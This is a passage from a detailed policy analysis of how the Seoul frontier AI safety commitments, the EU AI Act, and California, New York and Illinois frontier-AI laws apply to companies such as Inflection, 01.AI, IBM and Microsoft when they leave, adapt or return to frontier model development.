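3. A company with no frontier model has no such development to demonstrate, so it need not publish. (Interpretation.)
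4. What matters is whether the company has a frontier model when a duty falls due, not whether it once had one. (Interpretation.)

On this reading, the undertaking is conditional, so a company that develops no frontier models keeps it without publishing a framework. Conditional promises are ordinary and honest, but this one is hard to check because outsiders cannot see a developer's unreleased models. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it owes nothing or has broken its word.

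The strongest objection is that the signatories led others to expect a framework. Many philosophers hold that a promise binds because the promiser knowingly invited someone to rely on it. At the signing, Reid Hoffman spoke of "our safety framework", although most of Inflection's model builders had already left. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, Sean White told Tech Brew that he saw Inflection as one of seven companies leading in "building these frontier models". A company that describes itself this way cannot easily claim to be exempt because it has no frontier model.

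A defender could fairly answer that a press statement does not change the commitment's text and that White was explaining why he had taken the job. But the company would still be relying on an exemption it never mentioned.

### Every signatory had to publish

A stricter reading separates the duty to publish from the duties about conduct:

1. "The above organisations", all of them listed by name, undertook to publish a framework by the summit in France. (Text.)
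2. The signatories included no exception for a company whose plans change. (Text, by omission.)
3. The footnote limits which models a framework must cover, not which companies must write one. (Interpretation.)
4. A company can write thresholds and rules for stopping before it has a model to apply them to. (Interpretation, with some support in paragraph IV, which asks for the processes companies "intend to follow".)

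This reading gives the names and the date some work to do, and it matches the UK government's announcement that each company would publish.

Its weak point is the phrase "how they have achieved this". A company that never developed a frontier model cannot show how it developed one responsibly. If it published anyway, it might have to invent thresholds for a model it had no plans to build, and readers would learn little from them. The deadline also produces a strange result for latecomers. MLex reported that the UK government added four companies on the Friday before the summit, so a company starting from nothing would have had a weekend to write its framework.

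The objection is weaker against a one-page document. The Seoul text sets no minimum length, so IBM could have written one explaining why it has no frontier model and what would change that.

### Duties that resume on return

It is also possible to treat the conduct duties as dormant while a company has no frontier model:

1. The conduct duties apply to frontier models, and the commitments contain no expiry date or withdrawal procedure. (Text.)
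2. Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, a company can fall outside it and later meet it again. (This follows from the text.)
3. A company outside the definition has not been released from its promise. The duties have nothing to apply to until it returns. (Interpretation.)
4. Paragraph I calls for risk assessment before and during training "as appropriate", so a returning company needs to recognise its return before the new model is finished. (Interpretation, based on the text.)
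5. The company should therefore say publicly, when it leaves, how it would recognise that point. (Interpretation.)

Someone who thinks a company without a frontier model owes nothing could accept most of this, because a standing promise about frontier models applies again once the company has one. They would disagree about preparation, and above all about the public statement in the last step.

Magic, a start-up building coding models, set a precedent for promising in advance. In a policy quoted by METR, it committed to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. It described illustrative danger levels for cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and possibly biological weapons before it had finished the tests. Magic chose to do this, so its policy is evidence that such a promise is workable, but not that the Seoul text requires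 one.

The best argument against the last step comes from paragraph VII, which requires openness about how a company carries out paragraphs I to VI. If those paragraphs don't apply to anything the company does, it has nothing to disclose under paragraph VII. Someone who makes a promise that depends on a future event has to watch for that event, but the promise alone doesn't require an announcement. A duty to announce has to rest on the purpose of the commitments, which was to let outsiders judge how developers handle severe risks.

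A company can be required to publish by the deadline and also have its conduct duties resume if it returns to the frontier, because publication and conduct are separate duties. This combined reading fits the document better than a complete exemption does. It is consistent with the footnote and keeps the list of names and the date relevant to every company that signed.

### Whether leaving calls for a public update

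The update clause is the most promising textual basis for requiring a company to announce that it has left the frontier, because it commits companies to explaining changes of approach publicly. A company that once tested its models for severe risks and now has none to test has greatly changed what it does under paragraph I.

Signatories already announce changes much smaller than leaving the frontier. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ends with a log of what the company changed since the first version and why. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, and aligned the framework's scope with new regulations. It also changed its scheduled review from every six months to at least every twelve months. It would be odd if a signatory had to explain a new review schedule but could close its frontier programme without announcing it.

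But a company could argue that the wording does not require it to announce its exit. The signatories expected approaches to change because of "the evolving state of the science", and they promised updates on their approaches to meeting the outcomes. A company that leaves because it has run out of money is not responding to new science, and it has no new approach to meeting the outcomes because it no longer has a frontier model. Taken literally, the clause probably does not cover such an exit. The clause's purpose provides a stronger case for an announcement, since governments and customers have more reason to know that a safety programme has ended than that its timetable has changed.

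Inflection's position is harder still because it lost its team before it signed. It had no later change of that kind to report, and the better time to explain its position was when it signed. But it did need to correct its public safety policy from October 2023, because most of the people who had worked under that policy had left.

In his interview, White gave part of an explanation, but he did not connect Inflection's withdrawal from the race to the Seoul commitments. He also told Tech Brew that because Inflection is a public benefit corporation, people can ask how they can know it won't "just make some decision and abandon us". By issuing a formal notice, Inflection would answer that question in advance.

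### A minimal exit notice

The notice could be short. An invented company, Example AI, might publish this:

> Example AI stopped training general-purpose models from scratch on 1 March because it could no longer afford competitive training runs, and it has no plans to resume. Customers can still use its last such model, Example-3. In February, the model scored 12 points below the best published result on a graduate-level science test and 20 points below on a software engineering test. Until it withdraws Example-3, Example AI will monitor the model for misuse and repeat its tests every six months to see whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. The head of security is responsible for this work. The company now adapts other developers' models and checks each one for weakened safeguards before release. Example AI will publish a full safety framework before it starts a training run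 above 10²⁵ FLOP, an adaptation that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or any project meant to match the leading models. It will review these conditions every March.

The first paragraph gives a reason, as the update clause requires. Readers can use the test scores to check the claim that the company is behind, which they couldn't do if it said only that it had "left the frontier". Outsiders can hold the company to the last paragraph if it returns to the frontier. That paragraph takes its limit on adaptations from Microsoft, which treats fine-tuning as substantial when it uses more than a third of the base model's compute.

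Parts of the notice, including the regular tests of an overtaken model and the checks on adapted ones, go beyond the Seoul text. A company could omit these and still tell the public what it had stopped doing, why, and what would count as a return to the frontier.

The notice would reveal no trade secrets, but a company leaving the frontier might still resist publishing it and stay vague about how its models compare with the leaders'. Customers and investors may value a reputation for building advanced models, and admitting that it trails by 20 points could reduce the company's sales.

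### The readings applied to five cases

The readings often agree about what a company should do today. They differ most on the missed deadline and on preparation for a return.

| Case | Only frontier developers owe anything | Every signatory had to publish | Duties resume on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same while the leaders move ahead | Duties end when the model no longer matches the best | Framework due by the deadline | Duties pause, and the company says what would restart them |
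| The company left before signing | Nothing due, unless an older model still matches the best | Framework due by the deadline | Duties are dormant from the start |
| The team moves to another signatory | Each company owes duties only for its own frontier models | Both companies owe a framework | The old company's duties pause while the new employer's apply |
| The company post-trains another developer's model | Duties apply if the result matches the best | Framework due, whoever trained the original | Duties resume if the result matches the best |
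| The company returns | Duties apply once a new model matches the best | A missing framework is already overdue | Duties resume at a point announced in advance, before training |

Under both readings that depend on frontier status, a developer could have no duty to retest an unchanged model that has become riskier to use. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that equals the best in the world, and tests show that it gives little help with weapons. By December, three competitors have overtaken it, so the developer would have no duty to test it again. Someone then publishes a reliable way around its refusals, and customers start connecting it to laboratory software, which makes the model riskier in use than it was in January.

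Under Paragraph I, companies are to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which suggests that a duty attached to a model at release should last until the developer withdraws the model. The footnote does not specify whether a model has to match the leading models only at release or for as long as people use it. Continuing the duty is therefore an interpretation, but it fits the reason for testing much better than ending the duty when a rival releases a stronger model.

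Microsoft also accounts for changes after training. It repeats its first round of tests at least every six months for models within its framework, because fine-tuning and new tools can make an existing model more capable. If Inflection-2.5 counted as frontier AI when Inflection signed, then by the same reasoning the company would have had to keep assessing it while customers used it through the API.

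### Companies that left before they signed

A company that gives up frontier work and then signs the commitment won't break it while it stays out of that work, but it may mislead anyone who doesn't know it has left. If the company is at fault, it is for what it allowed others to believe when it signed.

The comparison is inexact for Inflection, which sold a copy of its technology but kept its model. If White was right about how highly that model ranked, the conduct duties could still apply to it, even though most of the people who built it had left. If he exaggerated, an exemption for companies without frontier models becomes more plausible, but so does the complaint that Inflection misled people.

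01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, was another signatory in this position. It reorganised its model-training teams in December 2024. According to KrASIA (2025), members of its pre-training team had received offers from Alibaba's Tongyi division by the end of that month, and Alibaba Cloud absorbed its infrastructure team. In an interview on 7 January, Lee said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models. TechNode (2025) described the change as abandoning the pre-training of trillion-parameter models in favour of smaller, faster ones.

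One month after that interview, the UK government added 01.AI to the list of Seoul signatories. The company may have agreed earlier, perhaps before the reorganisation, so the dates do not prove that it signed knowing it had left the frontier. But it was on the list by the Paris deadline, and METR still listed it among the companies without a framework in December 2025.

Lee was more definite than White about the limits of future work, saying 01.AI would not train a model larger than its existing one, Yi-Lightning. With a sentence on what the company would do if it changed its mind, his statement would have been close to an exit notice.

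### When the team joins another signatory

Companies made the Seoul promises, not engineers. When a team changes employer, its old company is still committed, but the team's work now comes under the new employer's promise, if there is one.

Inflection signed the Seoul promise after employees had left for Microsoft, so the promise never covered their work there. Its White House commitments of July 2023 and its safety policy of that October came before they left. Microsoft signed the Seoul promise on the same day as Inflection, so its own promise covered their work from the start. Microsoft had also been one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023.

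The detailed arrangements in Inflection's policy did not move with the team. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published eleven months after the deal, has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision to release a model. On paper, the former Inflection staff came under clearer limits but no longer had an independent safety team with a say over launches, although Microsoft also provides for internal audit and board oversight.

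Microsoft first screens the most capable models with tests of general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and software engineering. A model with frontier-level results then goes through a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its full abilities and rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.

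In 2025, a model entered this process if Microsoft was optimising it for frontier capabilities, expected it to have them, or pre-trained it with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as performance beyond the existing frontier, including a "significant jump" in a single area. The Seoul definition is broader because it also covers models that only match the leaders. A Microsoft model that equalled its best competitor could therefore have been frontier AI under the Seoul commitments without entering this process.

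MAI-1-preview, which Suleyman's division unveiled in August 2025 as its first large language model, probably fell below both thresholds. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models* reported that Microsoft had trained it on roughly 15,000 H100 chips. Inflection-2 had used 5,000 H100s and about 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of the same length and efficiency on three times as many chips would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of Microsoft's limit. The model ranked about 13th on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers, so it did not advance the frontier in general use. Microsoft could still have screened it if the team had been aiming for a more capable model.

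In February 2026, Microsoft replaced these criteria. It now screens any model that falls under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act, as well as any model it has substantially fine-tuned. Microsoft says the framework governs its own development of frontier models, so it can cover the former Inflection team's work, though it is harder to tell whether it covers a particular model.

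MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that the division announced in June 2026, is a good test. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the model uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token, out of almost a trillion in total. The division trained it on 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion that emphasised science, mathematics and code. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

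That is about 70% of the compute Inflection reported for Inflection-2 in 2023, and it is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the lowest compute threshold in the laws Microsoft names. But the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which Microsoft AI ran for thousands of steps and used to train three specialist models. If that work added 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over 40% of the earlier training, the total would reach the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these figures whether the model had to go through the screen.

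Microsoft AI's own descriptions also leave it unclear whether MAI-Thinking-1 met the Seoul definition of a frontier model. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) calls it a medium-sized model and ranks it among the strongest of its size. On a separate product page, Microsoft AI markets it as a "frontier-class model in its tier". The model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old. MAI-Thinking-1 was probably outside the Seoul definition too, because the definition requires matching the most advanced models across a wide range of tasks, and this score shows only that it equalled one rival's earlier model on a programming test.

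Microsoft AI carried out internal red teaming, commissioned independent red teaming and trained the model on safety as well as usefulness. Microsoft also applies a broader AI governance programme to every model it develops. The only uncertainty is whether Microsoft had to use the stricter process designed for severe risks.

Microsoft's promises also did not cover Inflection-2.5, the model the team left behind. Inflection and its replacement staff were responsible for any new safeguards it needed.

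In a similar move, 01.AI employees went to Alibaba, which is not a Seoul signatory, so no Seoul promise covers the models they build there. Lee told KrASIA that the two companies had formed a joint laboratory for very large models, which might give 01.AI some responsibility for the results. But he said Alibaba led the laboratory and did the large-scale training, so any responsibility would be slight.

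### Adapting another developer's model

The Seoul definition does not require a company to have trained its model from scratch. The signatories promised to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, and a product built around another developer's model could be such a system. On that interpretation, a company is back at the frontier if it adapts a frontier model and sells the result, however little it spent on training, but not if it adapts a weaker model.

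Inflection's work on Nvidia's Nemotron and 01.AI's current business raise the question of what the commitment requires after a company leaves the frontier. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* reports that 01.AI no longer builds foundation models. It fine-tunes open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and installs them on customers' computers with software for searching company data.

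A company that builds on another developer's model can leave severe risks to that developer only if it has made suitable promises. Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments and has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and Z.ai, which signed under its former name of Zhipu, had no framework on METR's December 2025 list. A company that builds on their models cannot assume that the original developer has promised to test for severe risks or to stop if the results are bad.

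Microsoft's one-third rule catches only very large adaptations. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model the size of MAI-Thinking-1 on 100 billion tokens, with the same number of parameters active for each one. The compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the share is:

100 billion ÷ 33,550 billion ≈ 0.3%

The company could do more than a hundred times as much fine-tuning before reaching the limit, but a run well below the limit can still weaken a model's refusals or add specialised knowledge. The limit makes sense for spotting a large gain in general ability, which usually takes a lot of compute, but not for deciding whether an adaptation is safe. Microsoft partly addresses this by repeating its deeper assessment when significant fine-tuning might affect a dangerous capability in a model it has already assessed.

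A sensible rule for a company like Inflection would require it to publish a framework if an adapted model came close to the leading models, and to check every adapted model for lost safeguards, whatever its rank. Only the first requirement has a basis in the Seoul text.

### Returning to the frontier

A company that returns to the frontier has to decide when its duties begin again. Nobody can be sure that its new model matches the leading ones until training is well advanced. If the company waits until then, it will have missed the chance to assess the risks before training and may not have arranged protection for the unfinished weights.

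An earlier signal would be better, and some are public. A new investor, a large chip order or a changed contract can each make frontier work possible again. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft from an exclusivity constraint before it unveiled seven of its own models at its developer conference in June 2026. This was not a return in the same sense, because Microsoft had not left the Seoul commitments and had released its own models before. But anyone waiting for the June announcement would have learned of the change in strategy late.

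The start of a large training run is probably the most practical point at which to require a framework, because the company already knows how much compute it plans to use and nobody has to predict a test score. A fixed compute threshold would be cautious, since the leaders' runs would keep growing and a company would have to write a framework well before it caught up. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, expects the compute used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. If he is right, a threshold set at the scale of today's largest runs would apply in three years to a run with a thousandth of the leaders' compute.

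Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a run below the limit may produce a surprisingly capable model. The example notice therefore also covers any project meant to match the leaders and calls for a yearly review. Inflection would need such a rule more than 01.AI would, because White says Inflection is still building bigger models than before, while Lee has ruled out very large training runs.

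## Who is bound when the law sets the threshold

Four recent laws bind AI developers based on what they train, sell or earn, whether or not they have signed a pledge. The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The table lists the rules as of December 2026.

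| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Safety framework | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act requires risk assessment and mitigation, but not a published framework | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
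| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Write, implement and publish | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Implement, publish and adhere to | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same revenue test, with a compute test that appears to follow California's | Publish, update every year and pay for an outside audit | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the audit and apparently the framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

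### The European rules

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is almost the Seoul definition of frontier AI, but EU lawmakers, unlike the Seoul signatories, added a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as having systemic risk.

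A provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand information or access to the model, and can order a company to withdraw it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Parliament and the member states delayed other parts of the Act in 2026. However, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models already apply and that the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August.

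Providers of less powerful models have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model without charge under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duty but must still meet the other two.

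### The American rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, comes closest to turning the Seoul promise into law. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website, according to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk, with examples that include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that evades its developer's control. A developer covered by SB 53 could not comply by publishing a document like IBM's newsroom post, which contains no threshold.

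New York originally planned a harsher law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had first passed, so a developer now risks $1 million instead of $10 million the first time it breaks the law, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that. They also adopted California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

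Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The audit requirement starts in January 2028. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, groups the framework requirement with the audit, separately from the provisions that start in January 2027.

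The European fine is far larger for a big company. IBM's annual revenue is more than $60 billion, so a 3% fine would be well over a billion dollars, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### IBM and Inflection under each test

The next table uses the earlier compute estimate for IBM's Granite 4.2 and Inflection's own figure for Inflection-2. It assumes Illinois uses the same compute threshold as the other two states.

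| Test | IBM | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model, above 10²³ FLOP | Met, at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Met by Inflection-2, if the company offered it in the EU |
| EU systemic risk, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably not met, at about a quarter of the limit | Too close to call, at about 10²⁵ |
| State compute test, above 10²⁶ operations | Not met, at about a thirty-seventh of the limit | Not met, at about a tenth of the limit |
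| State revenue test, above $500 million | Met | Almost certainly not met |
| Framework required by a state | No | No |

IBM's revenue is more than a hundred times the threshold in the revenue test, but the states require a framework only from companies that pass both tests. Inflection has roughly 60 employees and would need revenue of more than $8 million per employee to pass the revenue test.

IBM's position under EU law is a little less certain than the compute estimate suggests, because the Commission counts more than the training run. It includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even for data the developer later discards. IBM trained Granite 4.2 on a trillion tokens of synthetic code. Suppose it generated ten times that amount with a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about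 two operations per parameter:

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total would then be about 4.7 × 10²⁴, less than half the limit. With a generator four times as large, the total would be just over 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning would add to either figure. Granite is probably below the limit, but only IBM has the records to confirm it.

The presumption applies above 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection reported using roughly that amount for Inflection-2, and the Commission allows a 30% error in a provider's estimate, so the reported figure doesn't settle whether the model is over the threshold. If Inflection made Inflection-2.5 by training Inflection-2 further, the additional compute would count too, because the Commission treats a model and its provider's later work on it as the same model.

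Inflection released both models before the EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives providers of such models until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rule covers only models supplied in the EU, whether through an API, a download or a chatbot. The UK figures for visits to Pi do not show whether Inflection supplied its models there, since the UK is outside the EU. Pi has also moved to other models, so Inflection may have no 2023 models left on the EU market by the deadline.

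### The EU code of practice

IBM has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI but Inflection has not, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. The code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with duties they have under the EU AI Act whether or not they sign.

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies to providers of models with systemic risk, who are asked to write a safety framework and share it with the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

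IBM's signature therefore does not commit it to a safety framework for Granite if Granite falls below the systemic-risk line. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code, a company with no systemic-risk model may still adopt the safety chapter voluntarily and specify which of its models the measures will cover. The Commission's list does not show whether IBM has done this. Doing so would be a straightforward way to supply the thresholds missing from its Seoul response.

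Inflection broke no rule by not signing the EU code of practice. If it provides a general-purpose model in the EU, it has to demonstrate compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information.

A company can withdraw its signature at any time, an option the Seoul text does not mention. Withdrawal has limited effect, because the company's duties under the Act continue.

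### Leaving the frontier and coming back

Under EU law, the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the model's risks throughout its life, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run and to continue for as long as the model is available and in use. A developer that stops training new models, or loses its team to a competitor, still has this duty for any systemic-risk model it sells.

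When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it can ask to be released from the duties that follow, but it has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts that this standard rises over time, so a company could use the argument for an old model that has fallen behind. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model harmless. The duties continue while the Commission considers the request. If it agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

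Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company whose model the Commission has designated can request a review after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the company can try again six months later. The article gives no similar right to a company whose model was over the compute limit from the start and which offered no argument when it notified the Commission. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders can see which companies the stricter duties cover.

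The law is clearer than the Seoul text about a company that returns to training large models. Before a large training run, a developer must estimate the compute it will use. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The duty to notify therefore does not depend on whether the finished model matches the most advanced models.

Under the American laws, whether a company must have a framework depends on its revenue as well as its models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and earns $600 million that year, then $400 million the next. New York requires it to have a framework in 2027 but not in 2028, even if customers still use the model.

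The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the companies covered as those that "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model. Taken literally, this wording means a company remains a frontier developer after it stops training, though it needs a framework only in years when it also passes the revenue test.

### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which have a one-third rule similar to Microsoft's for fine-tuning, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that amount, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

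A company fine-tuning a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token would reach even the lower of those limits only after training on about 560 billion tokens. Inflection's post-training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super probably fell well short, which would leave Nvidia as the provider under EU law. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

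The one-third figure is only an indication, however. The Commission's underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who removes a powerful model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal. The guidelines allow that argument without saying that it would succeed.

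A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the full duties to assess and reduce risk.

### What a compute limit gets wrong

Compute is easy to estimate before training begins, but the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is stronger than the older Inflection-2, but by the earlier estimate it took less compute to train, not counting reinforcement learning. On those figures, Inflection-2 is closer to triggering the EU presumption.

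Distillation widens the gap because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model that a smaller one imitates. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a large model, which it keeps to itself, and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP teaching a small one to copy it, including the compute used to generate the large model's answers. The small model counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the limit, even if it has learned many of the large one's dangerous capabilities.

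The Commission can respond by designating the small model or by changing the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an MLex report on an internal note. The note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, but gave less priority to revising the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July.

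The revenue test in the American laws creates another gap. In 2023, Inflection hoped to scale up its training a hundredfold, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the states' compute threshold. But it gave its chatbot away. If these laws had existed and Inflection had found investors to pay for the run, it could have built one of the most powerful models in the world without having to publish a framework. It would have had only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, such as reporting serious incidents.

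### Whether breaking a pledge is itself unlawful

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge can violate the law if the pledge misled its customers. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

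The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. It has also acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The Safe Harbor cases are the closest parallel to Seoul, because companies joined that scheme voluntarily too.

A case over a missing safety framework would be harder to win. The FTC would have to argue that the promise was likely to influence customers, and probably few people chose Pi because Inflection signed the Seoul commitments. Reid Hoffman's reference to "our safety framework" was not plainly false either, since Inflection had published a safety policy in 2023. IBM claimed only to align with the commitments' "core objectives", which is too vague to disprove easily, and most of its customers are organisations with their own lawyers.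 The FTC and the courts have much more experience with privacy promises than with AI safety pledges, and it is still unclear how the ban on deception applies to the Seoul commitments.

The new state laws remove much of this difficulty for the companies they cover. New York requires a large developer to adhere to the framework it publishes, so the state can penalise a breach without showing that anyone relied on the document. California's SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models. IBM and Inflection are below the compute threshold in both states, so anyone seeking to enforce their Seoul promise in an American court would still have to rely on general law.
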